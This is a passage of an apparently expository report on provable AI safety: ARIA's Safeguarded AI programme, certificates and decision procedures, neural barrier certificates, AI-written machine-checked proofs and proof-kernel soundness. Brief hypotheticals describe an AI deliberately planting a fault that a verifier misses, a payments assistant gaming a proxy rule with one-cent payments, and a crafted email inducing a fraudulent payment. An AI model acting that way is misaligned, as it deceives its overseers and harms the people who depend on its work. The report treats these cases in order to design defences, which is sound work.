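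ARIA wrote that it was "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". No decision procedure could cover every model on its list, because the list includes general programs, for which the halting problem is undecidable. The plan relied on certificates that a program can check efficiently.

In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page listed 15 active theory projects and 7 closed ones. One of the closed projects, led by Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh, was to design the core representation. ARIA said it would build on quasi-Borel spaces, a form of probability theory that also covers random functions. On the page, ARIA still described the single definition as an intended output.

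Some research papers address parts of the problem. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) sets out what a general theory of systems must define, including how systems connect and when one is a simplified version of another. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) concerns systems whose behaviour is not fully determined, and cites the programme's original thesis. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), partly funded by ARIA, concerns a problem that can arise when AI systems write probabilistic programs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems write such programs as one way to build world models.

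### Why the programme changed

ARIA originally planned to spend £18 million on machine learning systems that could use the new languages, but it later cancelled this part of the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. He said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default". ARIA would instead broaden its tools into a general kit for mathematical assurance, covering software and hardware as well as physical systems.

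ARIA later moved the applications of its *Safeguarded AI* programme to cybersecurity as well. The original applications, such as energy networks, were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than general access through a chatbot. ARIA explained on the programme page that AI had advanced faster than it projected. The plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might hold back powerful AI that people could also use to do serious harm, which ARIA now considered disproved.

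Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in the revised thesis of May 2026. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. She writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects in September 2026. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner tries to break each system they verify.

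These reasons do not include the language proving impossible, and Ammann still wants it to cover infinite and continuous systems, and uncertainty both with and without probabilities. But specifications are much easier to write for cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A rule that the firewall forwards only messages from authorised senders resembles A to D and needs no definition of harm. Ammann suggests that for scientific models with uncertain causes, the aim may have to shift from proving the models correct to proving them consistent.

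### The gap between the model and the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered errors in the code, but a short circuit could still have ruined the landing.

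The size of the gap depends on the requirement. The proof that the function `pay` respects the daily cap holds no matter how suppliers behave, so it relies mainly on the computer and the payment records. A proof of F would also rely on a model of suppliers, clinics and patients.

A harder case comes from biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that approves DNA orders only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Critics reply that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, starting from detailed measurements that nobody can make. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

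Defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. A proof that a virus cannot infect people might only need to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Alternatively, the proof could show that a machine makes only the DNA sequences on a list that a panel of biologists has judged safe. Both proofs are more feasible because they prove less. The first assumes that the virus cannot cause harm in any other way, and the second relies on the panel's judgement being correct.

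People are at least as hard to model as cells. Dalrymple and colleagues would describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and require the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids false precision, but the guarantee is useless if the set is too large. If M allows suppliers to react to anything in any way, it contains a model in which a supplier stops deliveries because the company paid on time, so the verifier can approve only inaction.

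Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a dangerous AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is not a strong argument, because the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might try, not just the one plan an attacker needs. Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them.

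They recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the model is wrong, with a simpler backup system ready to take over. The guarantee was always conditional on the model, and monitoring tests that condition, though some critics consider it an admission that there is no guarantee. Monitoring helps most when errors show up before they do damage, as they may in a power grid. For the payments assistant, a monitor might not detect an error in the model of the insulin supplier until deliveries stopped.

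Some defenders limit the proposal to areas that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains, and do not expect it to make chatbots safe. On that view, the company might get a guarantee about the effects of the assistant's payments, but not of its messages.

### Can any language define harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely. In Young's argument, O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if harm is defined outside the specification, then I(O; I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

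The proof starts from the premise that harm, being external to the specification, contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine harm completely, which contradicts this premise. But the premise assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Information theory implies only that I(O; I) cannot exceed H(O), and the two can be equal. For example, whether someone approved their own payment is a fact about the company, external to the formula for requirement A, yet the formula classifies every payment correctly.

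Young is more persuasive about disagreement. In one example, an AI system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Minimising total harm favours the five, and minimising the worst harm to any individual favours the one. A language with arithmetic can express either rule in a single line, the first with a sum and the second with a maximum. But people disagree about which rule is right, and a more expressive language will not settle that disagreement.

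Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and suggest using several specifications at once. The company could let the assistant act only when its action is acceptable under every definition the company takes seriously. This works when the definitions mostly agree, but in a case like that of the injured patients, no option satisfies both rules, so a person has to decide.

Another approach is to replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the rule is that no medical supplier may go five days without a payment, the assistant could comply by sending each one a cent. They also discuss conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as an AI system having no incentive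 to influence the outside world. That condition would be useless here because the assistant's job is to pay other people.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole system may be more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define what it means for a self-driving car to avoid collisions even though they cannot define correct recognition of every object. The payments company has no formula for "forged invoice", but it could require that any medical supplier's invoice still unpaid after a day go to a named employee. A decidable temporal logic can express this rule if the list of suppliers is fixed, and the rule would have brought the insulin invoice to someone's attention. It would not help with a kind of harm nobody at the company had thought of.

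## Can a certificate replace a decision procedure?

ARIA planned to rely on certificates because no decision procedure could cover all its world models. An engineer, a solver or an AI system can use any method to find a certificate, such as a proof or an invariant, because the checker will reject a faulty one. A company can often show this way that a system meets a particular requirement. But a decision procedure has other uses too, and even a very strong AI prover can replace it in only some of them.

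### Untrusted finders and trusted checkers

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. The program's author uses the machine code to compute a formula, called the verification condition, whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The owner's computer then recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof is valid for that formula. If somebody altered the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer be valid, but if it is, the altered program also obeys the policy.

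The author does much more work than the owner, mainly because every loop needs an invariant. But the author does this work only once, and the program can then run without safety checks. Necula's hand-written network packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard language whose interpreter checked every memory access.

Solvers can divide the work in the same way. Suppose a policy contains four rules about who approves a payment: Ana or Ben; Ana or not Ben; not Ana or Ben; not Ana or not Ben. No combination satisfies all four. A SAT solver can record why in a proof log, whose first line is "Ana approves". To check this line, the checker assumes that Ana does not approve. One rule then requires Ben's approval and another forbids it, so the checker accepts the line. If Ana approves, the other two rules contradict each other about Ben, which completes the proof. Many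 solvers write such logs in the DRAT format. The checker can be far simpler than the solver, whose heavily optimised code may contain bugs.

A certificate can also cover a single result of a program, an approach Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) describe in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. For example, a sorting program can return, along with the sorted list, a record of where each item came from. A checker then needs only one pass to confirm that the list is in order and that every original item appears exactly once. For one 1,000-line compiler optimisation, a general correctness proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year, while making the optimisation produce a certificate on each run took 200 lines and three person-weeks. However, users learn of a fault only when a run fails its check.

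The payments assistant could do this by sending each day's list of payments with a record that links every payment to its invoice and approval. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that produce verifiable certificates along with their results.

### An invariant for a simple controller

A controller that runs indefinitely needs a certificate for all its future behaviour. Suppose the assistant also tries to keep the company's cash balance near a target, and let x be the balance minus the target, in thousands of pounds. Each day the assistant halves this difference, while unforeseen receipts and bills add an amount w between −1 and 1, so x becomes 0.5x + w. Initially x is between −1 and 1, and the company wants it always to stay between −3 and 3.

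A program could compute the range of possible values day by day. The values are within 1.5 of zero after one day, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three. The range keeps growing by less each day, so a program that waits for it to stop growing never finishes.

The invariant "x is within 2 of zero" settles the matter with three checks:

- It holds at the start, because 1 is less than 2.
- Every step preserves it. If x is within 2 of zero, then 0.5x is within 1, and adding w gives a result within 2.
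- It excludes the unsafe values, because 2 is less than 3.

All three are statements of linear arithmetic without quantifiers, so an SMT solver can always decide them. For the middle one, it searches for an x within 2 of zero and a w between −1 and 1 that make 0.5x + w greater than 2 or less than −2, and finds none. Other invariants would work too. Each step preserves a bound c exactly when 0.5c + 1 ≤ c, so any c from 2 to 3 is enough.

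Slightly richer systems, in which different linear rules apply in different regions, can simulate any Turing machine with only two variables, as Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in 1994. The digits of the two variables store the two halves of the machine's tape. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such system, whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. But if someone proposes an invariant made of linear inequalities, a solver can still decide the three checks, because they remain linear arithmetic, with one step check for each region.

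### Learned certificates for neural controllers

Engineers use similar certificates for controllers with more complicated behaviour, including neural networks. A barrier function assigns a number to each state, low for the initial states and high for the unsafe ones, and no step can take the system from below a chosen threshold to above it. In the cash example, the distance of x from zero is a barrier function with threshold 2. A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares a Lyapunov function to stored energy, which is lowest at the resting point and falls along every path towards it. If nothing unforeseen happens, w is always 0 and x² is a Lyapunov function for the cash balance, because it falls to a quarter of its value each day.

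For systems with random disturbances, engineers use supermartingales, functions whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list the conditions for such a certificate: at most α on initial states, at least β on unsafe states, and a falling expected value in between. If the function is also never negative, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most α/β, or 1 per cent when α = 1 and β = 100.

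A neural network can represent any of these functions. Training penalises the network at sampled states where it breaks a condition. An SMT solver then searches all states for a remaining violation, and any it finds becomes new training data. Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, writes that finding such a function is hard and checking it is easy. Checking is easy at a single state, but the conditions must hold at every state, and checking that for a neural network can be difficult.

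*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) describes checking as the main bottleneck. Its method uses linear bounds over small regions, as α,β-CROWN does, but bounds the network's rate of change as well as its output. The method checked a barrier function with two layers of 64 units in 1.66 seconds, while the solver dReal took 635 seconds. It took 145 seconds on a larger network on which dReal timed out. On one small network, it still took 2,147 seconds and used about three million regions.

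A system's structure can matter more than its size. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any variable or input never lowers the next state. The cash example is monotone, so x = 2 and w = 1 give the highest next value of x, and checking that one case is enough to show that x never rises above 2. Under certain conditions, the number of cases to check grows only in proportion to the number of variables. By contrast, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that even a search for counterexamples, which is weaker than a proof, failed on a system with 12 dimensions. Alavi and colleagues' method needs only a simulator, not equations, but its guarantee holds only if the simulator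 is accurate and the system is monotone.

Other work covers randomness and temporal logic. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports controllers for four noisy systems, one of them chaotic, with certificates that each system reaches its goal while avoiding danger with a probability of at least 95 per cent. *Neural model checking* uses networks as certificates for LTL formulas, and *Let a neural network be your invariant* extends the method to safety properties of hardware designs. Requirement C would need both an invariant for approvals and a falling quantity for complaints. *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the certificate while the system runs, for cases where a full check would take too long.

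### Language models as finders

A language model can also write certificates as ordinary formulas. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM2Cert* on 105 stability and safety problems. The model proposes a certificate and, if needed, a controller. The system then turns the conditions into separate statements to prove and sends each one either to SMT solvers or to a second agent that writes Lean proofs. Failed attempts and counterexamples go back to the model, which may propose up to five certificates. The system verified certificates for 81 problems, 18 more than with a single proposal and no feedback.

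In one problem, the rules of motion contain a cosine and the state can be any pair of real numbers. Z3 does not support cosines, dReal requires a finite range for every variable, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt, with a proof that uses only one fact about the cosine, that 1 + cos x is never negative.

Cao and colleagues then ran each method separately on all the conditions from the 81 successful certificates. The results differ sharply between polynomial systems, whose arithmetic is mostly decidable, and the other systems.

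| Systems | SMT alone | Lean agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (41) | 41 verified, 1.65 seconds on average | 30 verified, 512 seconds on average |
| Other (40) | 18 verified, 8.3 seconds on average | 34 verified, 638 seconds on average |

Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition increased the number of certificates SMT verified only from 58 to 59. The sample favours both methods, because it includes only certificates that the two methods together had already verified. The results still suggest that an AI prover is most useful outside the decidable fragments and is a poor substitute for a solver inside them.

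### Which truths have certificates?

A class of questions is decidable exactly when every "yes" and every "no" has a certificate that a program can check. If all these certificates exist, a program can decide any question in the class, though extremely slowly, by trying every string in order of length until it finds a certificate for either answer. Conversely, the record of a decision procedure's run is itself a certificate. AI may find certificates much faster than this search does, but it can't help where no certificate exists.

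For many safety questions, some true answers have no certificate. In a system with unlimited counters, a finite run certifies any violation of a safety property. If every safe system also had a certificate, we could decide whether a system is safe by searching for both kinds of certificate at once, but this question is undecidable. Any sound certificate format must therefore leave some safe systems without a certificate.

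Alavi and colleagues cite a theorem that a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier function. If the system is safe, one such function is 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 at every other state. But computing its value at a given state may require solving the original problem, and there may be no description of the function that a program can check.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that every sound proof system for arithmetic misses some truths. The same is true for first-order temporal logic and for SMT formulas that mix quantifiers, addition and arbitrary functions, because no program can list all the valid ones. Adding an axiom makes more truths provable but never all of them.

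In ordinary first-order logic, every valid formula has a proof, but no computable function of a formula's length limits how long its shortest proof may be. If one did, a program could decide validity by trying every proof up to that length and answering "no" if none worked, but validity is undecidable. So a company that has searched for a proof for a year without finding one cannot calculate how much longer would be enough.

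A stronger proof system may have a much shorter proof of the same theorem. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument for a general version. Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T cannot prove. If we add A as an axiom, every statement of the form "A or φ" has a proof only slightly longer than φ, because it follows directly from A. If a computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in T could be, we could decide whether T proves "A or φ" by searching all proofs in T up to that limit. This is the same as deciding whether T proves φ when we add "not A" as an axiom, which no algorithm can do for every φ. So no computable function limits how much adding A can shorten proofs.

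This is a reason to use a strong system such as Lean, though the argument does not show that requirements like A to D benefit. The shorter proofs are also worthless unless the new axiom is true, or at least consistent with the other axioms.

A decidable language may lack short certificates too. If every unsatisfiable propositional formula had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates), which most complexity theorists doubt. Proof length also depends on the proof system. For example, n + 1 payments cannot all have different approvers if there are only n employees. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs of this fact in resolution, a basic system for SAT, grow exponentially with n. Stephen Cook had already found proofs of polynomial length in a system that can introduce new variables, as DRAT can. For linear arithmetic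 with quantifiers, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974, without relying on any conjecture, that the shortest proofs of some true statements grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

Certificates can be long in practice. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

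### What else a decision procedure provides

Proving that a requirement holds is only one use of a decision procedure. In the table below, we assess how far a strong AI prover could serve the other uses in a language that has no decision procedure.

| Service | Example | Does a strong prover restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | The assistant always respects the cap | Largely, but some truths have no proof |
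| "No" answers with counterexamples | Two simultaneous payments break the cap | Largely, where one finite run shows the violation |
| Consistency checks | All the company's rules can hold together | Partly, since some consistent rules have no certificate |
| Comparing policies | The new policy allows nothing the old one denied | Partly: one call can show a difference, but showing that there is none takes a proof |
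| Re-checking after a change | A programmer edits the payment code | Partly, if the old proof survives or the prover can repair it |
| Synthesis | Build a shield from the requirements | Partly: the prover can write a program with a proof, but may find neither that nor a proof that no program would work |
| Predictable cost | Answer every policy question within a minute | No |

Proving that first-order rules are consistent is harder than proving that they contradict each other. Any contradiction has a proof, but showing consistency usually requires describing a situation in which all the rules hold, and that situation may have to be infinite. For example, suppose every audit leads to a later audit, "later" puts audits in order, and no audit is later than itself. No finite set of audits satisfies these rules, so a program that tries one finite example after another will never finish. An AI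 prover could suggest numbering the audits 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prove that the rules then hold, but no method can prove consistency for every consistent set of rules.

Re-checking matters most when policies change often, as Progent's do during a task. In a language without a decision procedure, each edit may start a new search for a proof, of unknown length. Most of Tao's proof survived when he changed a constant, but a company that edits a policy every hour also needs the remaining repairs to be quick.

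The running time of a decision procedure is not always predictable either, since many have enormous worst cases. A language with a polynomial-time procedure, such as OWL 2 EL, gives a firmer bound. With a prover, the company can set a time limit but cannot know in advance which questions the prover will answer within it.

### When the search finds nothing

A company could search for a proof and a refutation of a claim at the same time. If its proof system can prove or refute the claim, one search will eventually succeed. AI can speed up both searches, so together they may work almost as well as a decision procedure for many questions that arise in practice.

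If both searches fail, we still don't know whether the requirement holds. Cao and colleagues call this outcome "search exhaustion", and 24 of their 105 problems remained unresolved. Older tools had verified two of the 24, though some of those tools used looser conditions.

A search that finds no violation can still be evidence that a program has none. Suppose that one program in ten has a fault and that the search detects 95 per cent of known faults in tests. If it finds nothing in a new program, the probability of a fault falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, provided that the new program's faults resemble those in the tests. For requirement E, the assistant writes the program itself, so if it wanted to hide a fault, it could choose one that the search misses. A checked proof does not depend on the author's intentions, so it is the better requirement where the stakes are high.

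The harm from a failed search depends on what the company does next. The launcher for requirement E can reject any program that lacks a proof, and a company that cannot compare two policies can keep the old one. In either case, the company may lose something useful, but it does not take on a new risk.

Undetected contradictions are more dangerous. Suppose the company uses a list of assumptions about suppliers to prove that its payments are safe, but two of the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept the proof even though it shows nothing about the real suppliers. Searching for a contradiction and finding none gives only weak protection. The company can get stronger protection by also requiring a certificate of consistency, such as one example of supplier behaviour that satisfies every assumption.

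## How well do AI systems produce machine-checked proofs?

Writing a machine-checked proof about a large program used to take specialists years. In 2026 AI systems wrote such proofs about more than a hundred software libraries and formalised two of the most difficult proofs in mathematics. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because the proof checker rejects their mistakes. Early versions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could already complete many complex proof steps, but they still needed an expert as "project manager", according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

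### Security proofs for 123 libraries

The broadest evidence about software comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study with the verification company Theorem. It builds on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more harnesses, which are small test programs that pass an input to its functions.

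*Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method for turning fuzz tests into theorems. A compiler combines the library and a test harness into one program for RISC-V processors. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq that the program meets its specification, and Rocq's proof checker checks it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property proved is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries.

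A 64 MB input has about half a billion bits, so no computer could try every possible input of that size, but a proof can cover them all.

The proofs are very long. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines.

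Many of the programs did not have the property at first. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try.

The theorems do not cover programs with several threads, libraries that load while a program runs, or faulty hardware. *Pre-QED* points out a more basic limitation. Each harness uses the library in only one way, so the proof can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, if a harness opens a payment file, reads it and closes it, the proof would not cover an application that opens two files at once. *Pre-QED* proposes harnesses that model every legal use of a library, and provides them for 29 libraries as open challenges because they are harder to prove.

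Claude also proved some stronger properties in the study. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published zlib standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The interpreter matched standard Python on 99.95 per cent of 1.7 million randomly generated programs.

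### The comparison with seL4

The usual benchmark for the effort of verification is seL4, an operating system kernel that people verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it does not crash. Comparing the 20 person-years directly with Claude's work on the libraries therefore exaggerates the improvement.

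A fairer comparison is with xv6, a small teaching kernel that AI agents verified in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The main theorem covers the kernel together with the programs that run on it, such as one that repeats its input. The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it, and another in the mathematical model of the processor. The theorem assumes a particular order in which processors that share memory see each other's changes.

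Most computers that run such software have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86. The team used frontier models guided by human experts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib contains, and generated about six billion tokens. The finished proof uses about 29,500 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

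The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records theorem statements and the dependencies between them. An agent could use a statement before anyone had proved it, so many agents could work in parallel. Other agents usually checked first that a statement was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

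In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

AI agents found enormous proofs in Lean even though provability in Lean is undecidable, but they had a great deal of help because mathematicians had already written down the arguments. The Fermat agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof and divided it into theorems that averaged about 440 lines each. They were therefore searching for many short proofs, most of which had a known outline.

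Even with this outline, the agents could not predict how long the work would take. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof needed a result the project had rated as months of work. On the fifth morning, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but the agents finished it that evening.

### When nobody knows whether the claim is true

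Fermat's Last Theorem was already known to be true, so it made sense for the agents working on it to try again after a failed attempt. A company does not know whether a safety requirement is true. If its assistant checks two simultaneous payments against the same outdated total, requirement B is false and has no correct proof. An agent that looks only for proofs may keep trying until its budget runs out, when it should have been looking for a counterexample.

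AI systems can produce arguments that people have not already written down. Anthropic notes that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced novel mathematics. But mathematicians already had strong reasons to believe the hypothesis, including extensive numerical evidence. The software libraries are a closer parallel to safety requirements, because the claims about them were often false at first. Claude could fix the program and then prove the claim about the repaired version, whereas mathematicians cannot change the whole numbers to make a conjecture true.

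Verifying a system is easier than purely searching for a proof if someone understands the system well enough to repair it. The payments company could make its assistant reserve part of the cap before each payment, which would remove the error and give the proof a simple invariant. If the fault were instead the language model's tendency to trust forged invoices, nobody would know which parameters to change, and retraining might not remove the tendency completely.

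### Benchmarks for verified code

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems that tests whether AI systems can turn an English description into a verified Lean program. For each problem, the system writes a formal specification and proves that it is equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. When CLEVER was published in 2025, the best systems completed one problem.

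Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all with tools for searching Lean's libraries. The best result was 59 of 161. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with the agents' ability to find proofs. Claude's first attempts to match the reference specifications ended as follows:

| Outcome | Problems |
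|---|---|
| Claude proved the two specifications equivalent | 59 |
| The reference specification was wrong | 66 |
| The specifications reflected different but defensible readings | 22 |
| Claude's own specification was wrong | 9 |
| Both specifications were wrong | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

Across all their tests, Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the reference specifications and defects that made four problems impossible. CLEVER's designers reviewed and accepted all these findings. On problems without such faults, the agents' success rate reached 96.2 per cent. That figure depends partly on the agents' own judgements of whether their specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements.

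If people supply the specification, the agent only has to write the program and its proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of 423 such problems in Lean with up to 50 calls to the model per problem. Repeated attempts with access to Mathlib's search tools made a large difference. Yao also found that having one agent direct several others to try different approaches solved more problems of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

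### Are Dafny and Verus still easier than Lean?

Dafny is a programming language whose verifier, like Verus's, passes most of the proof to an SMT solver. To verify a payment loop in Dafny, an agent writes the loop invariant and perhaps a few hints, and the solver does the arithmetic. In Lean, the agent writes more of the proof itself.

Early results strongly favoured the automated verifiers, Dafny and Verus, over Lean. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported that language models could write verified programs for 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. AlgoVeri, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses the same 77 algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages. The order was unchanged, with success rates of 40.3 per cent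 in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean.

Yao's 95.0 per cent is on a selection of Bursuc and colleagues' Lean problems. A newer model with better tools can therefore reach a higher success rate in Lean than earlier models did in Dafny. The same agents might now do better in Dafny too, so Lean may still be behind. Agents also do well in Verus on larger systems. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, and its best agent completed over 80 per cent.

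These comparisons are only indirect evidence about decidability, because Dafny and Verus also allow quantified conditions that no solver can always decide. They mainly measure how much a solver's automation helps. The advantage is clearer for conditions within a decidable fragment, as Cao and colleagues found with polynomial certificates. An agent can also call a solver for these conditions and write proofs by hand only for the rest.

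### Keeping proofs up to date

Companies edit their software regularly, and each edit may invalidate a proof. The evidence on how well AI systems handle this is mostly indirect. In one case, experts had spent several months proving that a step in a compiler called CertiRocq preserves the meaning of programs. A language model used their proof as a template for a proof about a related step that differs in important technical ways. The model took 94.5 hours and produced about 6,000 lines. In another case, Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years.

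Both results suggest that agents can reuse an old proof when the new task resembles the old one. Neither measures how often agents can repair proofs of a program that people keep changing. The organisation of a proof also matters, because an agent can replace a theorem's proof without changing anything else if the rest of the project relies only on the theorem's statement. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files.

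Proofs about compiled programs, such as those for the 123 libraries, are particularly likely to become outdated, because a new version of the compiler can produce different machine instructions from the same source code. The company may accept this if an agent can write another 600,000 lines cheaply enough. Otherwise it may prefer a proof about the source code, which changes less often, although such a proof does not cover errors that the compiler introduces.

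### Proofs about frontier models

Nobody has produced a comparable proof about how a frontier language model behaves. All the programs in these studies are ordinary software, and the networks in the 2026 verification competition were far smaller than a frontier model. AI agents might well be able to prove that the program running such a model never crashes and always computes what the parameters define. This would not establish whether a cleverly worded email could cause the payments company's assistant to request a payment to a fraudster.

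Agents can verify ordinary software partly because a programmer usually had a reason for thinking the code would work, which an agent can reconstruct from the code and turn into an invariant. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a trained model recognises one forged invoice and accepts another, so an agent would have to find the argument as well as formalise it. The company can use AI provers sooner for its payment function, gate and launcher than for the model, since all three could be smaller than xv6.

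## Can the proof checker be trusted?

Nobody reads the very long proofs that AI systems write about software. People rely on the proof checker, or kernel, to reject every mistake, but the kernel is a program too. If a bug lets it accept a proof of a single contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything. Such bugs are called soundness bugs, and people using AI systems found many of them in 2026.

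### What a kernel has to get right

The guide *What is the kernel?* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check the elements of Lean's logical language. That minimum is large because Lean's type theory builds in several things that other logics derive. A mistake in any of the following can make the kernel unsound.

- **Universes.** Every type has a level, which may be a formula with variables, such as "the larger of u and v + 1". The kernel has to compare these formulas correctly for all values of the variables. Otherwise Girard's paradox could return.
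- **Inductive types.** Users define a type of data by listing the ways to build its members. The kernel has to reject definitions that no type could satisfy, and work out the correct rule of induction for the rest.
- **Reduction.** If the kernel made a mistake when simplifying expressions to compare them, it could take a proof about one amount as a proof about another.
- **Arithmetic shortcuts.** Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from zero, so adding a million by the definition takes a million steps. The kernel uses a fast arithmetic library instead, and the library's answers have to agree with the definition.

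HOL Light, a proof assistant for simple type theory, has a much smaller kernel. A commenter on Hacker News says the kernel is about 500 lines long and can evaluate little beyond applying a function to an argument. Users build everything else outside the kernel.

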